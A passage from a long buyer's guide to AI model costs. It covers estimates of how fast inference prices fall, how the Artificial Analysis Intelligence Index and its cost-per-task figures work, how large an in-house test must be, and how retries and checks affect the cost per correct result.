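To separate the causes, the researchers repeated the calculation for open-weight models, whose hosts have little profit margin to cut. Costs for those models fell 4.6-fold a year on the science test and 4.7-fold on the mathematics test. Hardware of a given performance became about 30% cheaper each year, which explains a factor of 1.4. The researchers attribute the remaining factor of about 3.2 on both tests to algorithms, in which they include better training data and designs such as mixture of experts. They attribute the faster fall among closed models to competition, which reduced suppliers' margins. Dividing the figures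 for all models by those for open-weight models gives a factor of about 1.2 for science and 2.5 for mathematics. The total yearly fall for science is therefore roughly 3.2 × 1.4 × 1.2, or 5.3-fold.

This split is uncertain. The estimate for algorithms depends on leaving out models that were poor value for money. Among all open-weight models, the cost of reaching a given science score fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, which is less than cheaper hardware alone would explain. The factor for competition is whatever remains after accounting for hardware and algorithms, so it would also include any technical advances found only in closed models.

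### Why record scores cost more each year

Gundlach and colleagues also found the opposite trend at the top. The cost of running whichever model held the record on a benchmark rose by 3 to 18 times a year. Both trends can hold at once because the record is a different score each year. In this invented example, the cost per task of any given score falls tenfold a year, while the cost of the record rises fivefold:

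| Score | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | $1.00 (record) | $0.10 | $0.01 |
| 75 | not available | $5.00 (record) | $0.50 |
| 85 | not available | not available | $25.00 (record) |

In the third year, a buyer who is still satisfied with a score of 60 pays a cent per task, while one who always uses the best model pays $25. This is one way company bills can rise while the price of every score on the list falls. In each year after the first, the new record score costs 50 times as much as the previous record does by then, because the two rates multiply.

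Some of the progress in benchmark scores comes from spending more. On GPQA Diamond, scores among the best-value models improved about half as fast when the researchers held the cost of the run constant. The difference was much smaller for mathematics and software engineering.

### Why estimates of the fall differ

Epoch AI estimates a faster fall. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates that prices have fallen by 47% per quarter, or about 13-fold a year, since 2023. The study tracks the lowest cost of reaching each score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. A summary of the study, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), gives the example of a 75% score on GPQA Diamond, which cost 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. That fall of more than 700-fold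 is unusually steep, since a rate of 13-fold a year would have lowered the cost about 45-fold over the same period.

At the low end of the estimates, *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds that the price per token at constant capability falls about 40% a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 10% to 59%. At the high end, *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a blog post by the software company CatalystNeuro, puts the cost of a given capability at a thirtieth of what it was a year earlier.

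| Source | What it prices | Period | Annual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | A token at constant capability, averaged over the models on sale | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A benchmark run at a given score, on the best-value models | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 12 times |
| Roodman | The cheapest way of reaching a given score | Since 2023 | 13 times |
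| CatalystNeuro | Artificial Analysis' cost per task at a given capability | Year to August 2026 | 30 times |

Zhu's figure is lower partly because it averages over good and bad buys, but even the cheapest capable models in Zhu's data fell in price per token by only 1.6 to 2.3 times a year. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the number of tokens a task takes. Roodman's study includes every effort setting, so a strong new model that reaches an old score with very little reasoning counts as a large price cut, which a price per token doesn't capture. Zhu also tried to calculate a price per task, but the token counts all came from the summer of 2026 and the results were too imprecise to show whether that price had risen or fallen.

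An earlier Epoch AI study from 2025 found that the price per token fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. Gundlach and colleagues estimate slower falls. They think this is partly because newer models write more tokens, which offsets some of the drop in price per token, and partly because their data start later and miss the rapid changes of the first years.

How fast the cost of a score falls also depends on how recently a model first reached it. Roodman and Bye report that the cost falls by a factor of 75 a year when a model first reaches the score, but by only 4.7 a year two years later. They suggest that the first supplier to reach a level can briefly charge a premium before competitors catch up. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern on GPQA Diamond, where the cost fell by a factor of 31 a year in the highest range of scores and 1.7 in the lowest.

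The method of fitting a trend line can greatly change the estimated rate of price decline. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* fitted one set of coding results in three standard ways and got halving times of 2.43, 1.41 and 1.03 months. At those rates, costs would fall by a factor of about 31, 370 or 3,200 per year.

All these estimates rely on benchmarks, which may exaggerate how fast prices fall. If a cheap new model was trained on the test questions, it can match an older model's score without being as useful. Zhu found signs consistent with this in six of the nine benchmarks that could be checked. Dropping those six barely changed the ranking of models, but in one version of the calculation it reduced the estimated annual price fall from 59% to 32%.

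### When to wait and when to compare again

A buyer can use these rates to estimate how long a price premium buys a lead. The lead ends when some model offers the expensive model's quality at the price that the cheaper one charges today:

| Price premium today | Months if prices fall 13 times a year | 5 times a year | 1.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| 4 times | 6 | 10 | 31 |
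| 10 times | 11 | 17 | 52 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's tokens cost four times as much as GPT-6.2 Sol's. On the two faster estimates, prices take between six and ten months to fall that far, so paying the premium gets a customer the same performance that much sooner. The lead can be shorter, though. A customer who chose GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 could get the same index score from GPT-6.2 Sol about two months later, in November, for about 15% of the cost per task.

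How long a buyer pays a premium for the best model depends on whether it needs a lead over competitors or only a particular capability. A trading firm that needs a better model than its rivals have must pay the premium for each new best model. A firm that needs a model good enough to read invoices pays it only until a cheap model can do the job. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open-weight models that could run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the best models of any kind.

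Waiting for prices to fall makes sense mainly for a single large job that isn't urgent. Suppose indexing an archive would cost $100,000 in model fees today. Waiting three months would save about $47,000 if prices fell 13-fold a year and $12,000 if they fell 1.7-fold. An organisation that would gain less than $12,000 from having the index three months sooner should probably wait, and one that would gain more than $47,000 should start now. Between those amounts, the decision depends on how fast the organisation expects prices to fall.

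For ongoing work, buyers usually save nothing by waiting for prices to fall. If a model costs $3,000 a month and saves $10,000 in staff time, the buyer loses $7,000 for each month of delay. The buyer can start now and switch to a cheaper model later. Waiting makes sense when the work would lose money at today's prices.

Long commitments are risky for the same reason. Martindale (2026), in *The price of AI is crashing faster than the rate of Moore's Law*, argues that such rapid falls limit the appeal of vendor loyalty and subscriptions. Suppose a supplier offers 30% off for committing to one model at a fixed price for a year. If the price of equivalent models falls fivefold over the year, a buyer who keeps switching pays about 50% less than today's price on average, so the discount is a bad deal. If the price falls only 1.7-fold, switching saves about 22% on average, so the discount is worth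 taking, especially as switching takes work.

Customers who stay with the same model rarely get these savings. Zhu found that the list prices of existing models fell by only about 7% a year. The average price of the models on sale rose slightly, so the whole fall in quality-adjusted prices came from new models that offered more for similar money. Half of the fall over the 18 months to July 2026 came in two months, February and September 2025, and there was no measurable fall in the last seven months.

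A comparison made on fixed dates could therefore find nothing new or miss a large price cut by weeks. It is reasonable to repeat the comparison every three months, and whenever a supplier releases a model in a relevant price range or changes the price of the one in use. The effort should be proportional to the bill. At Epoch AI's rate, delaying a switch for a quarter wastes at most about 47% of that quarter's fees. For an organisation that spends $1,000 a month, that is about $1,400, which might not cover the staff time for a proper test. For one that spends $100,000 a month, it is about $141,000.

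## Measuring capability with published indexes and with one's own tests

To compare models, a buyer needs a measure of capability as well as the cost of a task. Published indexes are free and cover hundreds of models, so they are useful for making a shortlist. Choosing from the shortlist usually requires testing the models on the buyer's own work.

### How Artificial Analysis builds its index

The Intelligence Index gives a quarter of its weight each to office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Artificial Analysis uses nine tests in the current version, 5.0.1:

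| Test | What the model does | Tasks | Attempts at each | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Produces spreadsheets, memos and other files for business projects | 91 | 1 | 15% |
| AutomationBench-AA | Carries out workflows across several business apps | 657 | 1 | 5% |
| GDP.pdf | Answers questions about long professional documents | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Makes changes to real open-source software | 132 | 3 | 15% |
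| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Does software and systems work by typing commands | 66 | 3 | 10% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Carries out scientific research workflows | 70 | 3 | 15% |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Solves research-level physics problems | 40 | 5 | 10% |
| AA-Omniscience | Answers factual questions on 42 topics | 3,000 | 1 | 15% |
| HLE-Diamond | Answers expert questions | 1,000 | 1 | 10% |

The weights determine how far a change on one test moves the index. Ten more points on FrontierCode raise the index by 1.5 points, while ten more on GDP.pdf raise it by 0.5.

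Some of the tests are much stricter than others. A GDP.pdf answer passes only if it meets every criterion for its task, of which there are about 13. A model that met each criterion 92% of the time, independently of the others, would pass about a third of the tasks. On AutomationBench, a model scores zero on a task if it breaks something it was supposed to leave alone, no matter how much of the job it finished.

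Language models do much of the grading. For AA-Briefcase, the firm uses Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models as judges, to reduce any bias towards work by models from the judge's own family.

When Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 4.1 in June, the index also had nine tests. The firm has since dropped five of them and replaced the other four with newer versions. One reason for these changes is saturation, which happens when the leading models all score so high that a test no longer separates them. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped the science test GPQA Diamond for this reason in September, and gave more weight to private questions so that developers couldn't game the index. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 in October, 60% of the weight was on tests with private questions or answers.

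Scores from different versions of the index can't be compared. The best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader in version 4.3 and 12 points behind in version 5. The firm launched a separate Progress Index alongside version 5 to track capability over time on one scale.

### What the index's cost per task measures

Each model's index score comes with a cost per task, which Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* defines as a weighted average:

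> cost per task = the sum, over the nine tests, of weight × (token fees for the test ÷ number of tasks in it)

The firm calculates the fees from token counts, as described earlier, but uses customers' typical share of input billed at the cached rate instead of the share in its own test run.

Suppose a model costs $20 per AA-Briefcase task and 2 cents per AA-Omniscience question. The two tests have the same weight, so AA-Briefcase adds $3 to the cost per task and AA-Omniscience adds 0.3 cents. In June, the firm described a simpler method, which divided the total cost by the total number of tasks. With today's tests, that method would give the 4,000 short questions 78% of the weight in the average, instead of 25%.

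About 70% of the index's weight is on tests in which the model uses tools, sometimes for hundreds of steps, so the published cost is roughly that of a long agent task. Sorting emails with the same model costs a tiny fraction of that.

The figure also changes when the tests change. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)*, which uses version 4.1.1, lists the model at 61 points and $1.67 per task. A buyer who compared that with another model's result from November would think Astra is better and far cheaper than it is.

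### Reading a chart of score against cost

Artificial Analysis plots each model's score against its cost per task and draws the price-performance frontier as a line. To find the frontier from a list, sort the models by cost, start with the cheapest, and keep each further model only if it scores higher than every cheaper one. These are six results from version 5:

| Model and effort setting | Cost per task | Score | Does a cheaper model here score as high? |
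|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Sol (max) | about $0.94 | 57 | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (low) | $0.98 | 35 | Yes, GPT-6.2 Sol |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (max) | $1.27 | 55 | Yes, GPT-6.2 Sol |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | $6.24 | 57 | Yes, GPT-6.2 Sol |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | $10.04 | 59 | No |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | $26.54 | 65 | No |

GPT-6.2 Sol rules out three of the other five. GPT-6.2 Astra, which scores 62, probably rules out Opus 5.5 at max as well. Astra's predecessor cost $6.24 per task, and Astra's prices are at least 20% lower, so Astra would have to use about twice as many tokens as its predecessor to cost as much as Opus.

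On the full chart from 17 November, Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI models made up most of the frontier, and Anthropic and Meta models made up the rest. Gemini 4 Carbon is therefore off the frontier despite scoring 60, because another model scores at least as high at the same or lower cost. Meta competes at the cheap end, where its Muse Ember scores 36, the same as Claude Haiku 5.5 at max, for a third of the cost per task.

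The model with the highest score is always on the frontier, whatever it costs, so being on the frontier doesn't mean a model is worth buying. Fable 5.2 scores eight points more than GPT-6.2 Sol for about 28 times the cost, and the chart doesn't show whether the extra points are worth the extra money.

The frontier also applies only to the index's mix of work. In October, six models each led at least one of the nine tests. Claude Sonnet 5.5 led AA-Briefcase, for example, and Gemini 4 Argon led AutomationBench. A buyer whose work resembles one of these tests should plot that test's scores against cost instead, because the frontier may differ.

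### Why points per dollar mislead

Dividing score by cost reduces the chart to one number, but it can rank a lower-scoring model first. If model A scores 40 at $0.50 per task and model B scores 60 at $1.00, A gets 80 points per dollar and B gets 60.

Suppose model A scores 40 and costs $0.50, while model B scores 60 and costs $1.00. A gives 80 points per dollar and B gives 60, so A is the better value. But if a free model scores 30, a buyer is only paying for the points above 30. A then gives 10 points for $0.50, or 20 per dollar, and B gives 30 points for $1.00, or 30 per dollar, which makes B the better value.

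The ranking depends on where the scale starts. If z is the score that counts as zero, the two models tie when:

> (40 − z) ÷ 0.50 = (60 − z) ÷ 1.00

The solution is z = 20. A wins if the starting point is below 20, and B wins if it is above 20. The index's own zero is partly a convention, because the firm chose which chess-style rating counts as zero on AA-Briefcase.

When prices are very far apart, the scale's zero point matters less, but the ratio is then little more than a ranking by price. In June, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 at $0.04 per task and GPT-5.5 scored 55 at $0.99, which gave them 1,100 and 56 points per dollar. Their order would change only if the scale started above 43. But a much weaker model that scored 5 at $0.001 per task would rank above both, with 5,000 points per dollar, even if it couldn't do the buyer's work at all.

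A buyer can avoid using a ratio of cost to score by setting a minimum score and choosing the cheapest model that reaches it, or by setting a budget and choosing the highest-scoring model within it. Neither method depends on where the scale starts. A ratio does make sense when zero means none of what is being measured, as with the number of invoices a model reads correctly.

### Why a published score may not carry over

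The weights in an index reflect its makers' view of what matters. In one index, FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science each count for 15% of the total. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46% on FrontierCode and 59% on Terminal-Bench-Science, while GPT-6 Astra scored 42% and 63%. Because the two tests have equal weight, the models tie with an average of 52.5%. A software company would still prefer Opus, which leads by four points on FrontierCode, and a research laboratory would prefer Astra, which leads by four points on Terminal-Bench-Science.

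A new model version can score higher overall and still be worse for some customers. GPT-6.2 Sol scored two points higher than GPT-6.1 Sol on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index but three points lower on the firm's separate index of coding agents. The firm traced the loss to a 14-point drop on a test that involves answering questions about software, where the new version is more likely to leave out key facts.

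The index barely covers some kinds of work. Its tests are mostly text and in English, and the firm tests other languages separately. For routine paperwork, a narrower index may be a better guide. The Decision Index from Artificial Analysis includes 1,500 documents, such as CVs, receipts and invoices, from which models extract facts and make decisions. It also tests whether a model's decision stays the same when the options are moved or reworded.

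Headline scores usually come from the maximum effort setting. In the October results, Opus 5.5 scores 58 at max and 35 at low, which costs about a tenth as much. The gap between settings has grown as the tests have become harder. GPT-6.1 Sol's range from low to max went from 10 points to 20 when version 5 of the index replaced version 4.3. A company that runs a model at low effort to save money may get performance much closer to Haiku's than to the model's headline score.

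A model's results also depend on the software that runs it. In several of the tests, an agent has up to 500 turns to finish a task, so a company whose own software stops after 20 turns can expect worse results. Scores on the same questions can also vary with who runs the test. Artificial Analysis and Surge AI, the company that created GDP.pdf, both run that test, but they feed the documents to the model differently and use different judges. Artificial Analysis warns that the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.

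Another problem is contamination, or training on the test questions, which may have affected most of the benchmarks that Zhu checked. Private questions make contamination less likely, but tests with public questions make up 40% of the index's weight. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score, 67%, on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has public questions. On FrontierCode, which is private, no open-weight model scored above 28%, and Artificial Analysis counts Kimi as open-weight. Contamination could produce that pattern, but the tests also reward different things, since FrontierCode scores depend on whether a maintainer would accept the change. Kimi also did poorly on Terminal-Bench-Science, whose tasks are public, so the pattern is weak evidence of contamination.

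Index makers deal with saturation by removing easy questions, which makes the gaps between models look larger than they would be on a mix of easy and hard work. The full CritPt v2 test has 70 problems, and the index leaves out 30 that seven leading models solved on every attempt. On the remaining 40, GPT-6 Astra scores 72% and Opus 5.5 scores 61%, a gap of 11 points. If both also solve the 30 easy problems, they score 84% and 78% on the full set, a gap of about six points. Many businesses have a larger share of easy tasks than the full test does.

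### Consistency and guessing

Most of these tests report the average success rate of single attempts. A model that has an 80% chance of succeeding on each task gets the same score as one that always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest. The second model is easier to work with, because its users can learn which tasks to give to a person.

A stricter standard counts a task as passed only if the model succeeds on every attempt. Artificial Analysis uses it in a separate test, AA-AnalystAgent, in which a model runs code to answer questions and gets five attempts at each of 80 tasks.

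The two standards can give very different results. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get five answers in a row right only 86% of the time, so its failure rate is 3% by the usual count and 14% by the stricter one. If it always failed on the same 3% of tasks instead, the two rates would be equal.

Models also differ greatly in what they do when they don't know an answer. AA-Omniscience measures how often a model guesses on questions it can't answer correctly, which Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate. In the November results, this rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at max effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives late October rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

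Suppose a company asks 1,000 factual questions, and each of two models can't answer 400 of them correctly. A model with a rate of 59% gives 236 wrong answers, while one with a rate of 4% gives 16 and mostly declines to answer the rest. Avoiding guesses has a weight of only 5% in the index, so going from 59% to 4% would add less than three points. A company that can't easily check facts might reasonably pick Gemini 4 Carbon even though it is off the frontier.

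### Testing models on one's own tasks

An in-house test can start from the random sample of real tasks that the buyer uses to measure costs. For example, an insurer that wants a model to summarise claims files could draw files at random from the past year and set some aside for staff to use when writing and improving the instructions. If staff tune the instructions on the test files, the results will overstate how well the model will do on later work. Instructions written for the current model may also favour it, so staff should put similar effort into the instructions for each candidate.

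Before anyone sees a result, the insurer has to define "done" as a set of criteria that a grader can answer with yes or no. For a claims summary, the criteria might be that the date and amount are right, that every injury in the file appears, and that the summary adds nothing that isn't in the file. Some errors should fail the whole summary, as a blocking check does in FrontierCode. A wrong amount might be that serious, even if an awkward sentence isn't. The test should apply the same standard that the insurer applies to its staff. If nobody would send back a person's summary for a missing middle initial, the test shouldn't fail a model for it.

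Graders shouldn't know which model wrote which result, because they may read one more generously if they know it came from the expensive model. Removing the names, shuffling the results and using the same layout throughout is enough. A language model can do the grading if people check a sample of its verdicts first. Artificial Analysis compared a model's judgments with people's before choosing it to mark short answers.

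Grading errors make two models harder to tell apart, even when the errors don't favour either model. Suppose the true success rates are 95% and 92%, and the grader passes one bad result in five and fails one good result in 50. The measured rates will be about 94.1% and 91.8%. The gap shrinks from 3 points to 2.3, and a smaller gap takes more tasks to detect.

Repeats show how consistent a model is. The insurer could run 50 of the files five times on each model and count how many each model gets right every time. New files are generally better than repeats for measuring average success, as they are for measuring costs.

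Every model should get the same tasks. Otherwise one of them may do better only because it happened to get easier files.

### How many tasks a test needs

Suppose one model really succeeds on 95% of tasks and another on 92%. Testers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, which is called the test's power, and no more than a 5% chance of finding a gap where none exists, which is its significance level. If each model gets its own separate sample, the number of tasks is about:

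> tasks per model = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates, and 7.84 comes from the chosen power and significance level. The result is 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0736) ÷ 0.0009, or about 1,055 tasks per model. With the imperfect grader described above, the number would be nearly 1,900.

Sharing the tasks usually reduces this number. A task on which both models succeed, or both fail, doesn't help to show which is better. Only the disagreements do:

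> shared tasks = 7.84 × (d − g²) ÷ g²

In this formula, d is the share of tasks on which the models disagree and g is the gap between their success rates. If the better model alone succeeds on 4% of tasks and the other alone on 1%, d is 5%, g is 3 percentage points, and the test needs about 430 shared tasks. The number is this low because the models fail on the same hard tasks. If their failures were unrelated, they would disagree on about 12% of tasks, and the test would need 1,055.

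The gap between the models matters even more. This table assumes that the better model wins four out of five disagreements, as it does in the example:

| True success rates | Tasks per model, separate samples | Shared tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 80% | 80 | 60 |
| 80% and 90% | 200 | 120 |
| 85% and 90% | 680 | 250 |
| 92% and 95% | 1,055 | 430 |
| 97% and 98% | 3,820 | 1,300 |

On the same assumption, a test with 100 shared tasks can reliably detect only gaps of about 12 points or more. Published tests have this limitation too. GPT-6 Astra's four-point lead over Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench-Science is about three tasks out of 70. Even with three attempts at each task, that difference is too small to establish which model is better at that kind of work.

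A buyer can compare two models on the same test by counting the tasks on which one does better than the other. If the models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 4 would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. A split of 6 to 2 is much weaker evidence, because one at least that uneven would happen 29% of the time. With ten such tasks, one model has to win at least nine to meet the 5% standard. The buyer should set the size of the test in advance, because adding tasks until one model is ahead will too often find a winner between equally good models.

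A small test that finds no difference between two models doesn't show that they are equally good, but it may show that the cheaper one rarely fails. If a model completes 100 randomly chosen tasks without a failure, its true failure rate is probably below 3%. An organisation that can tolerate a 3% failure rate may not need to know which model is better.

Grading can cost more than the model fees. Running 430 tasks on two models gives 860 results, which take a person about 72 hours to grade at five minutes each. For tasks with short, fixed answers, such as extracting an amount from an invoice, a program can first compare the two models' answers. Identical answers are both right or both wrong, so people only have to grade the ones that differ to find out which model is better. To estimate how often each model is right, the insurer would also have to grade a random sample of the identical answers.

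## Cost per correct result

A test on the buyer's own tasks produces a success rate and a cost per attempt for each model. Dividing the cost by the success rate gives the cost per correct result. To see why, suppose that each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, and that the buyer keeps trying until one succeeds. The buyer always pays for one attempt. With probability 1 − p it fails, and the buyer is back at the start. The expected number of attempts, N, therefore satisfies:

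> N = 1 + (1 − p) × N

The solution is N = 1/p, so the expected cost is c/p.

A cheap model that succeeds 60% of the time at $0.10 per attempt needs 1.67 attempts on average, so it costs $0.17 per correct result. A stronger model that succeeds 90% of the time at $1.00 per attempt needs 1.11 attempts on average and costs $1.11 per correct result.

At its current price, the stronger model couldn't close that gap by improving, because even if it never failed it would cost $1.00 per correct result. The more expensive of two models has the lower c/p only if its success rate is higher by a larger factor than its cost. Since success rates can't exceed 100%, a model that succeeds 60% of the time has a lower c/p than any model that costs more than 1.67 times as much. If buyers considered only c/p, few would have a reason to pay for a top-tier model.

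### A human expert as the fallback

When a model cannot solve a problem at all, its success probability is zero and c/p is infinite. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) handles this by calculating c/p separately for each problem and adding a human expert to the options. It takes the cheapest option for each problem, model or expert, and averages these costs over all the problems. It assumes that the expert always succeeds and is paid market rates. For a problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the expert needs about 12 minutes at up to $100 an hour, which comes to as much as $20.

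The researchers, who work at Stanford, ran ten models on up to 128 problems from each of six tests, eight times per problem. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the dollar figures are history, but the method works for any model. This table gives the average cost per problem for a buyer who has the expert and one model, using the best model in each group:

| Test | Expert alone | Lightweight model | Large model | Reasoning model |
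|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | $0.02 | $0.00005 | $0.0007 | $0.0011 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | $3.50 | $0.16 | $0.14 | $0.11 |
| BBQ (questions that probe social bias) | $0.10 | $0.0074 | $0.0062 | $0.011 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | $58 | $18.58 | $10.43 | $8.07 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | $12 | $1.31 | $0.96 | $0.21 |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition mathematics) | $20 | $10.67 | $8.67 | $2.03 |

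All ten models could add two-digit numbers fairly reliably, so the cheapest one had the lowest cost per correct answer. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, cost about two cents per sum, roughly what a person would have cost. On the two sets of competition mathematics, reasoning models had by far the lowest cost per correct answer. Erol and colleagues recommend lightweight models for basic arithmetic, large ones for knowledge and reasoning models for hard mathematics. Their results don't fully fit that recommendation, since a reasoning model was also the cheapest per correct answer on GSM8K and on GPQA Diamond, which they count as a knowledge test.

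Most of the cost in the AIME row is the expert's fee. The competition has 30 problems a year. If o3-mini, the best model there, never solved three of them, the expert's fee for those three would average $2.00 per problem across all 30, leaving three cents for the model. By the same calculation, the $15.33 for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, matches 23 unsolved problems. On hard work, then, the cost per correct result depends mostly on how many problems a model can't solve at all, and the model's token price hardly matters.

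Dividing average cost by average accuracy gives the opposite ranking. Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly in 12.5% of its AIME attempts, which cost about 0.02 cents each, so its cost per correct result is 0.2 cents, compared with about 2.6 cents for o3-mini. The small model looks more than ten times cheaper because this shortcut treats its few successes as if they could occur on any problem.

The human fallback also makes the result depend on local wages. When the researchers repeated the calculation with Indian wages, which put the cost of a person solving an AIME problem at $4.55, lightweight models compared slightly better because failures cost less to fix.

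Erol and colleagues also tried majority voting, in which the same model answers several times and the most common answer counts. Three or four votes didn't lower the cost per correct result on any of the six tests. Three votes cost three times as much as one attempt, so they lower c/p only if they more than triple the success rate. For a model that starts at 60%, even flawless voting would raise the cost per correct result from 1.67c to 3c. This comparison is a bit unfair to voting, because the formula assumes that the buyer can recognise a right answer, and people mostly use voting when they can't. Another technique, in which the model estimates how many tokens a problem needs and keeps to that budget, cut the cost by half on GPQA Diamond and by two thirds on GSM8K.

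### Recognising a right answer

Erol and colleagues show how much the formula depends on the buyer's ability to recognize a correct answer. They had Llama-3.1-8B guess letters at random on GPQA Diamond's multiple-choice questions. Its cost per correct result was $0.0002, compared with $8.07 for the best genuine option. But the low figure assumes the buyer can tell when a guess is right, which on these questions means already knowing the answer.

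In some work, a program can recognise a correct result. Software has tests, and the lines of an invoice have to add up to its total. Correct results are harder to recognise in other work. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of repeated sampling, tried majority votes and a separate model trained to score answers. Both were poor at picking out correct answers when these were rare among the samples, and the scoring model did especially badly.

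Even a good check lets some errors through. Suppose one passes 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. In 1,000 attempts, the cheap model from the example gives 600 right answers, of which 570 pass, and 400 wrong ones, of which 40 pass. So 6.6% of the results the buyer accepts are wrong, compared with 1.2% for the stronger model. Retrying doesn't lower either percentage, since each new attempt has the same odds of being right and goes through the same check.

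Retries can raise a weak model's accuracy only so far. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) concluded in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that no number of attempts would make a weak model as accurate as a sufficiently strong one. On two sets of programming tasks with incomplete tests, weaker models also produced more wrong solutions that passed the tests. When wrong solutions counted against a model, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

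A second check helps if it is independent of the first. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) calculates that when two such checks must both approve, the cheap model's share of wrong results falls from 6.6% to 0.7%, while the expected number of attempts rises only from 1.6 to 1.8. But two checks by the same model may well miss the same errors. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives an invented example in which 60% of wrong answers are convincing enough to pass a check most of the time. A single check passes 47% of the wrong answers, and a majority vote over many checks passes 60%.

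### Why the next attempt may fail too

The formula also assumes that every attempt at a question has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier results. In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) consider the reasoning behind cost-of-pass flawed for this reason. A model that scores 60% will eventually solve every question through retries if it has a 60% chance on each one. But if it always fails on the same 40%, retrying those questions doesn't help, and nobody can get the remaining answers for the $0.17 in the example. Zellinger and Thomson point out that attempts behave like independent draws only if each one uses a new question. Repeating a fixed question helps somewhat, but not reliably.

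That is a strong objection to dividing a benchmark's average cost by its average score, as a buyer in a hurry would. It is weaker against the metric as Erol and colleagues define it, because they estimate p separately for each problem. A problem that a model never solves then has an infinite cost for that model and goes to the expert.

Their definition doesn't remove the difficulty. Eight runs can't show whether a model is unable to solve a problem or just unlikely to, because a model with a 5% chance of solving it will fail all eight about two times in three. The calculation also assigns each problem to its cheapest solver, as if the buyer knew in advance which problems a model can't solve, when in practice the buyer has to pay for failed attempts to find out.

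How much retries help varies widely with the task. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gave a small model up to 32 attempts at arithmetic problems in base 7. Its success rate on three-digit addition rose from 8% on the first attempt to 98% with retries, but it never correctly multiplied numbers with seven or more digits. In *Bank-World* (2026), three models each attempted 25 banking tasks eight times. The Opus model passed six tasks every time, failed eight every time and was inconsistent on 11, while the Gemini model was inconsistent on 19 and never passed the other six. Retries can therefore help the Gemini model on more tasks, because its results are less consistent.

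In longer jobs, failures cluster on the same tasks. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested models on chains of 20 coding requests. The models completed 38% to 67% of the chains on the first attempt and 60% to 84% within eight attempts. If every chain had a 38% chance of success on each attempt, eight attempts would have completed 98% of them.

There is a rough way to express this overlap. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) treats attempts at one problem as a cluster, much as survey statisticians treat members of one household. If ρ is the correlation between the results of two attempts at the same problem, *UpSkill* (2026) estimates the number of independent attempts that k real ones are worth as:

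> k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

At a correlation of 0.5, eight attempts are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of attempts is equivalent to more than two. *UpSkill* describes the formula as crude, and the formula is better suited to explaining a disappointing result than to planning a budget.

For planning, it is more useful to know what one more attempt adds. *The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) considers a model that has a 90% chance of completing each task in one half of a set and a 10% chance for each task in the other half. If each attempt costs c, trying every task once completes half of them, at a cost of 2c per completed task. Nine tenths of the failures are hard tasks, so retrying the failures once raises completion only to 59%, and the cost per completed task rises to 2.5c. If the model had a 50% chance on every task, the same spending would complete 75% of them and the cost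 per completed task would stay at 2c.

Huang then applied this to existing records of OpenHands, a coding agent, which had run GPT-5 four times on each of 500 software tasks:

| Attempts allowed | Tasks completed | Spending per task | Cost per completed task | Cost of each extra completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.7% | $0.42 | $0.70 | $0.70 |
| 2 | 66.1% | $0.61 | $0.92 | $3.02 |
| 3 | 68.5% | $0.77 | $1.13 | $6.96 |
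| 4 | 70.0% | $0.93 | $1.32 | $10.14 |

If each attempt had the same 59.7% chance of success on every task, c/p would have stayed at $0.70 and four attempts would have completed 97% of the tasks. The agent completed only 70%, and the last completions cost about 14 times as much as the first. A company that values a completed task at $5 should allow two attempts. A company that would otherwise pay a programmer $50 to do the task should allow all four, unless handing the failures to a stronger model is cheaper.

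The increase isn't always so steep. Going from one attempt to four raised the cost per completed task by 90% for OpenHands, but by only 24% in a typical setup for customer-service conversations. Huang's retries also start from scratch, and an agent that learns what went wrong the first time could do better.

### Adding the cost of each check

If someone has to check every attempt, at a cost of h, the expected cost per correct result becomes:

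> (c + h) ÷ p

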